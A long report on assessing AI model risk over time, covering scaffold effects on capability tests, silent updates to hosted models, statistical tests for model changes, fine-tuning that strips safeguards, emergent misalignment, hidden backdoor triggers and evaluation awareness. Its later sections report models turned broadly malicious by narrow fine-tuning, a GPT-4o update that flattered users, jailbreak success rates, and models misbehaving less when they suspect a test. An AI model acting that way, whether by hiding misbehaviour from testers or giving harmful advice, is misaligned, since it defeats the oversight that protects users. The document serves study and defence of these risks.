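In software work, though, there is good evidence that competent testers already capture most of these gains. METR compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, commercial products that Anthropic and OpenAI tuned for their own models, and neither product gave a significantly longer time horizon. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in only 50.7% of statistical resamples, and quadrupling its token budget barely changed the result. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly reports that pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, although the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports somewhat larger differences on another coding benchmark, up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

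These studies mostly compare one working scaffold with another. They suggest that refining a good scaffold adds little, and *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, proposes the hypothesis that added complexity brings diminishing returns. They don't cover the case where a tester has unknowingly left out something the model needs. ARC Prize chose a minimal harness for sensible reasons and still measured much less than Astra could do. OpenAI says this was not the first surprisingly low score from a generic harness that dropped reasoning.

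The objection that these gains are foreseeable is weaker, because an assessor needs to know which scores better tools will raise and by how much. Starace preregistered a prediction that the most capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the results went against it. In an experiment cited in *Harness Engineering*, long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3, while a revised system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but still lists this as an open question. It seems fair to assume that further gains will be small for a coding model that several teams have tested well, but that assumption would be reckless for cyberattacks, where scores were still rising when the runs reached their token limits.

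### What an assessor can do

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available. In practice, testers would try more than one scaffold, including the one the developer uses in its own products, and raise the budget until the score stops rising. If they run out of money first, they should report the score as "at least" that figure and give the budget. Saved transcripts also help, because testers can often tell from them whether the model was stuck or had lost the record of what it did an hour earlier.

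How far testing should go depends on who might misuse the system. A dishonest employee with access to the payroll agent can reword his question many times but can't change the agent's scaffold, so the company can test its own configuration by repeatedly trying to misuse it. A thief who rents Model M directly can build any scaffold he likes around it, and the model's developer is in a much better position than the company to test for that.

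Even strong elicitation misses techniques that nobody has invented yet, so testers add a safety margin. They set the threshold for concern below the capability level they fear, for example by counting a task as passed if the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten. The margin can also cover later models. METR concluded from its tests of GPT-5 that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose certain serious risks, and later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be an incremental improvement of that kind. Choosing the size of the margin is mostly guesswork. In AISI's cyber example, a tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have needed a sixfold margin to cover what the same model did with 50 million. A margin that wide would also hold back many harmless models.

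Retesting lets an assessor replace some of that guesswork with measurements. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that key models scored significantly higher on that coding benchmark when Epoch AI re-evaluated them after a major upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026. An organisation could likewise retest for the abilities it worries about whenever a much better public scaffold or tool appears. A large fall in token prices is another good reason to retest, because an attack that cost too much to be practical in March may be affordable by December. Neither event would change the model's entry in an inventory, so someone has to watch for them separately.

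### When the weights are public

A retest is most useful when somebody can act on the result. If Model M runs only on its developer's computers and a new scaffold makes it dangerous, the developer can restrict its features, limit how often customers use it, or withdraw it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers who watch how customers use a model, and respond as its abilities grow, may need a smaller safety margin at release.

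A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control. It can take down the download page, but it can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can fine-tune it or add a new scaffold without telling anybody. The developer can decide whether to publish only once, so it has to allow for every improvement that people might find for as long as the weights remain in use.

This risk has some limits. AISI found that older models gain less from extra computation than newer ones, so an ageing model may have fewer capabilities left to discover. Outside researchers can also test public weights thoroughly and warn others about what they find. But the fingerprint in the inventory would still match the file that was originally assessed. If a retest in 2028 showed that a model from 2026 could break into payroll systems, the company could strengthen its own defences, but nobody could take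 the model away from the people who already had it.

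## Unannounced changes to hosted models and how to detect them

A developer that hosts a model, unlike one that has published its weights, can change it for every customer at any time. A silent update is a change that a supplier makes to a hosted model or its configuration without telling users or changing the model's name. If the supplier of Model M made a silent update, the payroll company's inventory entry would no longer be accurate.

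### What can change, and what pinning a version fixes

According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), suppliers may make such changes to improve performance, lower costs, handle heavy traffic or respond to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Suppliers also make some changes by accident.

Many suppliers let customers choose between a dated snapshot and an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of the model. An alias is a name that the supplier can point at a newer version whenever it likes. Choosing a snapshot is called pinning, and it protects a customer from only some changes:

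| Part of the system | Example of a change | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier fine-tunes the model to be friendlier | Yes, if the supplier keeps its promise |
| System instructions | The vendor adds a line asking for shorter answers | Only if the customer writes the instructions |
| Safety filters | The supplier loosens a filter that blocks too many harmless requests | No |
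| Routing | The supplier sends some requests to servers with a different set-up | No |
| Numerical precision | The supplier stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 to save money | Not necessarily |
| Serving software | New code for choosing the next token contains a bug | No |

Customers who use an alias have the least protection against unannounced changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 under an alias twice, two months apart. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. A company's assessment from the first date would have been wrong by the second.

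Pinning also can't help people who use a finished product such as a chatbot app, because the company behind it picks the version. Even for those who can pin, it only postpones the change, because the supplier eventually retires the snapshot.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known study of changing models, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The snapshots were dated, so the study didn't strictly test silent updates, but it shows what a customer using an alias could have experienced over those three months.

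GPT-4's accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become stupider.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper showed a change in behaviour, which many readers had mistaken for a loss of capability. In the paper's first version, all 500 test numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite", so neither was really testing the numbers. Most of the June programs failed to run because GPT-4 had started to wrap its code in formatting marks.

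Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, and the figures above come from the revision. It includes 500 composite numbers, and the March GPT-4 got most of them right. The two groups used different numbers, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every composite with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. The March model could probably identify composites with small factors and guessed on the rest. On programming, the revision supports the critics. With the extra text removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%. James Zou, a co-author, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

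For a risk assessor, a change in behaviour can matter as much as a change in capability. The payroll agent's software would break if Model M started adding formatting marks to its corrections, even if the corrections had improved. Safety behaviour can also change, as it did in GPT-4 between March and June. When Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions inside a popular jailbreak, the March version answered 78% of them and the June version answered 31%. A customer who had pinned the March snapshot for stability would have kept the weaker defence against that jailbreak.

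### An agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail an update that went wrong. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it in May 2024, all under the same name. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out another, which made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

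The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The company didn't proactively announce it because it expected the effects to be subtle.

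OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt (the instructions placed before every conversation) that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. Within about five days, ChatGPT users had the new weights, then the new weights with different instructions, then the old weights again. A quarterly review would almost certainly have missed all of these changes.

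OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates. These measures should help with sycophancy, but it is less clear that they would help with the next trait that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI says its evaluations won't catch everything.

### Grok's instructions

A hosted model's behaviour can change without retraining if someone edits its prompt. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that on 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that replies to posts on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to The Decoder (2025), the chatbot then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI had also blamed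 an unauthorised edit for an incident in February. Chauvin and colleagues count three cases in 2025 in which a modified prompt reached users on X. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

The May edit bypassed xAI's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers. xAI also started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This takes little effort and is useful, since anyone can compare today's prompt with yesterday's and reassess when it changes. Outsiders still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and an employee who can evade review might not publish his edit.

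### Faults in serving Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of Claude models' responses to three bugs in the systems that run the models. Pinning a model version would not have helped, because the bugs were outside the weights.

The first bug was in routing and, from 5 August 2025, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change misrouted more traffic. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request reached the wrong server would probably be sent back there. Some customers therefore had problems for a week while others saw nothing unusual.

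The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was in the software for choosing the next token. Some parts of it worked at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. It removed the workaround when it rewrote the code in August, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

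Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month because the complaints resembled the usual variation in feedback. Its benchmarks didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and it has promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

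A second round of complaints, in spring 2026, had a different cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product and related tools:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It told users in a dialog box, so this change wasn't silent, and reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March it tried to save computation by clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
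- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected. The caching bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing.

### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

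Customers can test for changes directly instead of waiting for suppliers' explanations, which in all the cases above came after the damage. A language model's output is partly random, so two different answers to the same question don't prove that the model has changed. When Chen and colleagues gave the same version of GPT-3.5 an opinion survey twice, between 2.8% and 7.0% of its answers changed. Between the March and June versions, 27% changed, far more than chance would explain.

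*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a formal test. For the payroll agent, it would work as follows.

The company writes 25 prompts and collects 10 answers to each from Model M on the day it completes its assessment. These 250 answers are the reference. Later it sends the same prompts with the same settings and collects another 250.

Next, it measures how similar the answers are. Gao and colleagues use a simple similarity score, called a kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If y and y′ are answers from the reference set, z and z′ are answers from the new set, and k is the similarity, the distance between the sets is:

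D = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z)

Suppose a prompt can be answered only "yes" or "no", and the old model outputs "yes" 80% of the time and the new one 60%. Two answers from the old model match 68% of the time, two from the new model 52%, and one from each 56%. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the model hadn't changed, the three match rates would differ only by chance, and the distance would be close to 0.

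Finally, the company estimates how large a distance chance alone could produce. It mixes all 500 answers, splits them at random into two new sets, recalculates the distance, and repeats this 1,000 times. Any difference between these shuffled sets is due to chance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the company concludes that something has changed.

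This procedure holds the false-alarm rate at 5% per test, so a company that tested every day would get about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed. A 1% rate would cut that to about four but would miss more real changes. Repeating the test after each alarm is probably better, since a second false alarm in a row is unlikely.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real change. With 10 answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against models with reduced precision or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, perhaps the least worrying of these changes. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It nearly always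 detected the substitution of a different model.

In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model. The endpoints belonged to nine companies and offered four of Meta's Llama models, whose public weights served as the reference. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 endpoints (35%) differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

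The 35% figure comes from tests run more than two years ago on companies that host somebody else's model, and a mismatch doesn't mean that an endpoint had changed over time or was worse. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that the team shared nothing with any provider before publication. A closed model such as Model M has no public weights to compare with, so the payroll company can check only whether the model's output still matches a sample the company took earlier, which might have come from a faulty server.

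### Cheaper tests

The method that Chauvin and colleagues published in 2025 needs only one token of output. Some suppliers return the log probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the answer. These contain much more information than the answer alone because they show how likely the other tokens were. The tester sends the single letter "x" repeatedly, averages the log probability of each token, and compares the averages from two dates with the same kind of shuffling test. Averaging is needed because the log probabilities vary even when nobody has changed anything. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the arithmetic is slightly affected by which requests share a batch and which chip runs them.

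Chauvin and colleagues made 58 slightly altered versions of each of five small public models and tested how well three methods could distinguish them from the originals. They scored each method by the chance that an altered model looks more changed than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their own method scored 0.915, against 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but all three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

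Sending each prompt once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $146 with Model Equality Testing. The difference matters to a researcher or regulator who wants to watch the whole market, but hardly to one payroll company, which could run a full Model Equality test every week for less than $20 a year at those prices. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found likely changes. The providers with the most of them ranged from 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks to 0.8 at Chutes. A yearly review would often find that an endpoint had changed since the last one.

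Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get round this with "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied to come first. They rely on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. If the scores of the top two tokens differ by g and the temperature is T, the model picks the leader with probability:

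p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When the tokens are tied, g is 0 and p is 50% at any temperature. If a small update gives one of them a lead of 0.01, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises to only 50.25%, which would take a very large sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so the model goes from giving each answer half the time to almost always giving the same one. A prompt with a clear favourite wouldn't reveal the update, because the model would give the same answer before and after.

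To find border inputs, the tester sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services tested. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only the output text. Chauvin and colleagues tried it on 131 live endpoints from 34 providers.

### What an alarm leaves open

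None of these tests would reliably have caught the incidents above. In early August 2025 Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, so a sample of 250 answers would have contained about two bad ones. The 2026 caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so sending the letter "x" would not have triggered it. None of the 58 altered models had an edited system prompt, so it is uncertain how well the log-probability method would have detected Grok's new instructions. A supplier could also send short, odd-looking requests to a different model from the one that answers payroll questions. A month in which the tests detect no change is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, particularly if the tester doesn't know how small a change the test can detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that none of the earlier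 drift studies it reviews states this limit.

An alarm does not show whether the risks have changed. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between pairs of endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. A supplier's move to new chips may shift every probability slightly without changing the risks, while fine-tuning a model to refuse less often may change the risks but barely alter its answers about payslips. Sycophancy in GPT-4o would also have been hard to identify this way, because each of OpenAI's five earlier updates to the model would presumably have set off an alarm too.

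Detection is still useful for triggering a reassessment, especially where neither the contract nor the law requires the supplier to give notice of changes. The payroll company could run a cheap test every night. After a confirmed alarm, it could repeat its payslip tests and have staff look for new abilities those tests don't cover.

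## Fine-tuning and the risk of modified models

A supplier's customers can also change a model. Suppose the payroll company fine-tunes Model M on 2,000 corrections that its clerks have approved, so that the agent drafts corrections the way the clerks would. The company now runs a derived model, which is a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compression or similar modification. The supplier ran its safety tests on the original model, so the company has to decide how far those results still apply to the derived one.

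### What the training changes

For each example, the training program works out how likely the model was to give the clerk's answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer likelier. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here sᵢ is the system prompt, uᵢ the user's request and aᵢ the answer the trainer wants. This is the loss from the original training, applied to a much smaller set of text.

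The formula doesn't reward the model for keeping its other behavior the same. None of the 2,000 corrections involves a request for malware, so nothing in the training would counteract the change if the model became more willing to write some. The same weights produce both payslip answers and refusals, so a change made for one can affect the other. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget some of its safety training, or that practice at being helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

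### Safeguards lost in 2023

To measure this, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model from Meta, then gave them 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
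|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Developers use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training, but fine-tuning on ten examples undid most of it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The lower two rows matter more to an ordinary company, because nobody chose that data to cause harm. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories, so a retest that sampled other kinds of request could miss most of the damage.

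Both models are long out of date. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Rim and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2025, a 6.51% rise in harmful responses after harmless fine-tuning.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 researchers reported a stranger effect, and a longer version of their work appeared in Nature in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time, as expected.

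The fine-tuned model also behaved differently on subjects unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it answered that AI should enslave humans. When a user said they were fed up with their husband, it suggested a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, which roughly means they were harmful in ways nobody had asked for. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

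In Betley and colleagues' controls, training on secure code didn't produce the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a security class, so the code alone can't explain the effect. They think it depends on the intent the examples imply, since an assistant that quietly gives flawed code to a trusting user looks malicious. Work they cite by Wang and colleagues, who found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model, fits this idea. Training on insecure code strengthened the feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately fine-tuned models show similar internal patterns, but that it is not yet known whether the same components cause the behaviour in each.

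The remaining control, a model trained to comply with harmful requests, did comply with them but didn't show the broad misalignment. The insecure-code models did show it, but they usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a company that retested only refusals would have passed them. Misaligned answers were also more common when the prompt asked for output in JSON (a machine-readable format) or Python code. The payroll agent probably writes its corrections in a similar format, so a retest in ordinary chat could understate the problem.

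### How well the effect replicates

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code. They counted the effect only where the insecure version was significantly worse. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds, and three other models showed it with one of the two. They also point out that the original team picked its eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6% instead of 20%.

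Insecure code may just be a weak trigger for misalignment in smaller models. Betley and colleagues summarise work by other teams that fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme sports tips. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 8 open models and 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in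 very different ways, which a single misalignment score would hide from an assessor.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping fine-tuning early can prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models mostly learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues tracked a different model during training and concluded that task performance and misalignment developed too closely together for early stopping to work. Early stopping also requires someone to test for misalignment during training, and customers who fine-tune a hosted model may not get the intermediate versions. With GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein had to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

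The payroll company probably has little to fear from a few wrong corrections in its records. In Wang's experiments, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. But that threshold comes from one task and might be lower for another.

### Three effects that need different tests

| Effect | What it could look like in the payroll agent | A test that might find it |
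|---|---|---|
| Lost safeguards | It reveals a colleague's salary when asked | Prohibited requests of many kinds |
| New skill | It gets better at finding ways around payroll controls | The original model's capability tests, repeated |
| Unintended general change | It gives an employee deceptive advice without being asked | Open questions on unrelated subjects, in the agent's own output format |

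Of the risks from fine-tuning, the loss of safeguards has the strongest evidence. The 2023 studies found large effects, and the compliant models that Betley and colleagues used as a control show that fine-tuning could still remove safeguards from later models. Anyone who assesses a model with public weights should assume that somebody will remove its refusals.

People usually fine-tune a model to give it new skills, and Snell's experiments, described earlier, showed that fine-tuning can bring out abilities a model otherwise seems to lack. But none of the studies in this section measured how much fine-tuning improves a current model at a dangerous skill, such as writing attack code. This is a serious gap, because the harm a model can do once its refusals are removed is limited by its abilities.

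It is well established that fine-tuning can change a model's general behavior in unintended ways, but these changes are hard to predict for any given model and data set. The main results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in the older GPT-4o, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models are free of it.

### One tested model, thousands of descendants

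Most public derived models are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models there. Users created 1,145,805 of them in 2025, or about 3,100 a day.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees across 1.86 million models. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantised copies, which store the same weights less precisely. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children, and most of the family descends from those two. The person who made a fifth-generation model may never have dealt with IBM or seen its tests.

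Some base models have far more derivatives. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and about 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba may be counting copies hosted elsewhere, but the twofold gap between its count and that of its main host suggests that nobody could contact everyone who runs a Qwen derivative.

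Records of which models were derived from which are poor. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) cites research that found no consistent tracking of versions or lineage on Hugging Face. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models on the site that had at least one user "like" or were ancestors of a model that did. They could link only 39,942, about 26%, to a named training dataset, even when they counted datasets listed by a model's ancestors. Laufer and colleagues found that documentation shrinks with each generation, and that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. Licence terms also got looser, and some models under Google's Gemma licence, which prohibits certain uses, had derivatives under licences with no such limits. Software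 may eventually identify missing parents by comparing models, but *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tested its method only on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

### Who should test, and when

A developer could test the base model as if somebody had already fine-tuned it. It would assume that the refusals are gone, train a copy for the skill it worries about, and measure the result before release. This is efficient because one assessment covers a whole family of models. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Qwen models were the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, so a few developers could cover most of the field. But the developer has to guess what data other people will use, and it can't do that well for emergent misalignment, where even the length of the answers matters. Partial prediction may be possible, since Zhang, Weckauff and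 colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

Retesting each derivative avoids the guesswork, and NIST suggests it in the Generative AI Profile. The payroll company knows its own data and can easily repeat its payslip questions, but it doesn't have the supplier's tests for cyberattacks or weapons and may have nobody who can interpret the results. For a hosted model, the supplier has both the tests and the modified weights, so it should run those tests before it lets the customer use the new version. When the weights are public, no one is in that position. The EU uses computing power to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties, but training on a few examples takes almost none.

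A retest can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of their test requests, but to 63.3% when the same requests contained a hidden trigger. A company that downloads a modified model from a stranger can't rule out such a trigger with ordinary tests.

Suppliers of hosted models can instead refuse fine-tuning, screen the data, or add safety examples to every customer's training set. In the 2023 experiments, adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones cut the harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Screening can catch openly harmful examples, and GPT-4 recognised all 100 of them. It would not help with data like Alpaca, which contains nothing objectionable. Screening also means the supplier reads the customer's data, in this case 2,000 people's salaries. None of these restrictions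 works once the weights are public.

### Most derivatives are harmless

Sceptics would be mostly right to say that concern about derivatives is out of proportion, since most are low-risk and nobody could assess three million models anyway. Many derivatives are compressed copies or do narrow jobs such as sorting images. Only 97,940 of the models that Erfan and colleagues counted, about 3%, had more than 100 downloads. Spending one hour on each of those would still take a tester more than 50 years.

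But download counts measure popularity, and a criminal needs only one copy of a model. The payroll company's own fine-tuned model would never be counted. It is better to choose what to test based on how capable the base model is, where the training data came from, and what the finished system is allowed to do. If the agent is fine-tuned on the company's own records and a clerk approves its corrections, it needs only a short retest. If the agent can submit corrections itself, or is built on a modified model from an unknown publisher, the company should test it much more thoroughly or choose another model.

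## Differences between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Suppose the payroll company retests its fine-tuned agent and the agent passes. The company now knows how the agent behaves with a few testers, on their questions and in their set-up, but it wants to know how the agent will behave with 4,000 employees over many months. Most of the reasons the agent's behaviour might differ apply to any software, but an AI model can also detect a test and act differently because of it.

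### Users, long tasks, permissions and other agents

Before its launch, the payslip chatbot refused all 50 of the testers' requests for a colleague's salary. A chatbot that disclosed the salary in response to 5.8% of such requests would still have a 5% chance of refusing 50 in a row. The result rules out a very high failure rate, but not one that would expose somebody's pay every month. Even this conclusion holds only if employees make the same kinds of requests as the testers, and 4,000 employees will think of requests that a handful of testers did not.

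Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of doing something it shouldn't, it has a 2% chance of doing so at least once in a 20-step test and a 63% chance in a 1,000-step job.

A model's behaviour also depends on how it is set up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in Anthropic's own chat product than without a system prompt. A company that read only the results for the chat product and then connected to the model directly, without those instructions, would overestimate how well it handles such requests.

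Companies often give an agent new permissions or memory after testing it. IT might let the payroll agent submit corrections without a clerk, as in the earlier example, or let it keep notes between conversations. If it keeps notes, an employee could tell it in March that he manages the sales team and ask in June for the team's salaries. A test that starts every conversation afresh would miss this. The company may also connect the agent to a second one that handles expenses, and the two could give each other information that neither should release, even though each passed its own test.

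### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. Assessors care mostly about whether a model acts on this recognition, but most published figures measure how often models say they are being tested.

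The best-known figures come from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers put models into invented situations that tempted them to misbehave, such as an impossible programming task that a model could falsely claim to have finished, and read the models' reasoning. OpenAI's follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), tracks how often a model's reasoning mentioned alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during one experimental training run that was part of o3's training. The share of answers whose reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one, but stayed at zero on tests of capability. OpenAI had not yet started safety training and had not trained the model on alignment tests.

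The researchers edited the model's reasoning to find out whether suspecting a test changed its behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed mentions of a test and less common when they inserted them. The effect was clear but partial, so at least in these scenarios the model looked somewhat safer than it would have if it had not suspected a test. Hobbhahn also asks how far to trust the other 80% of answers, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

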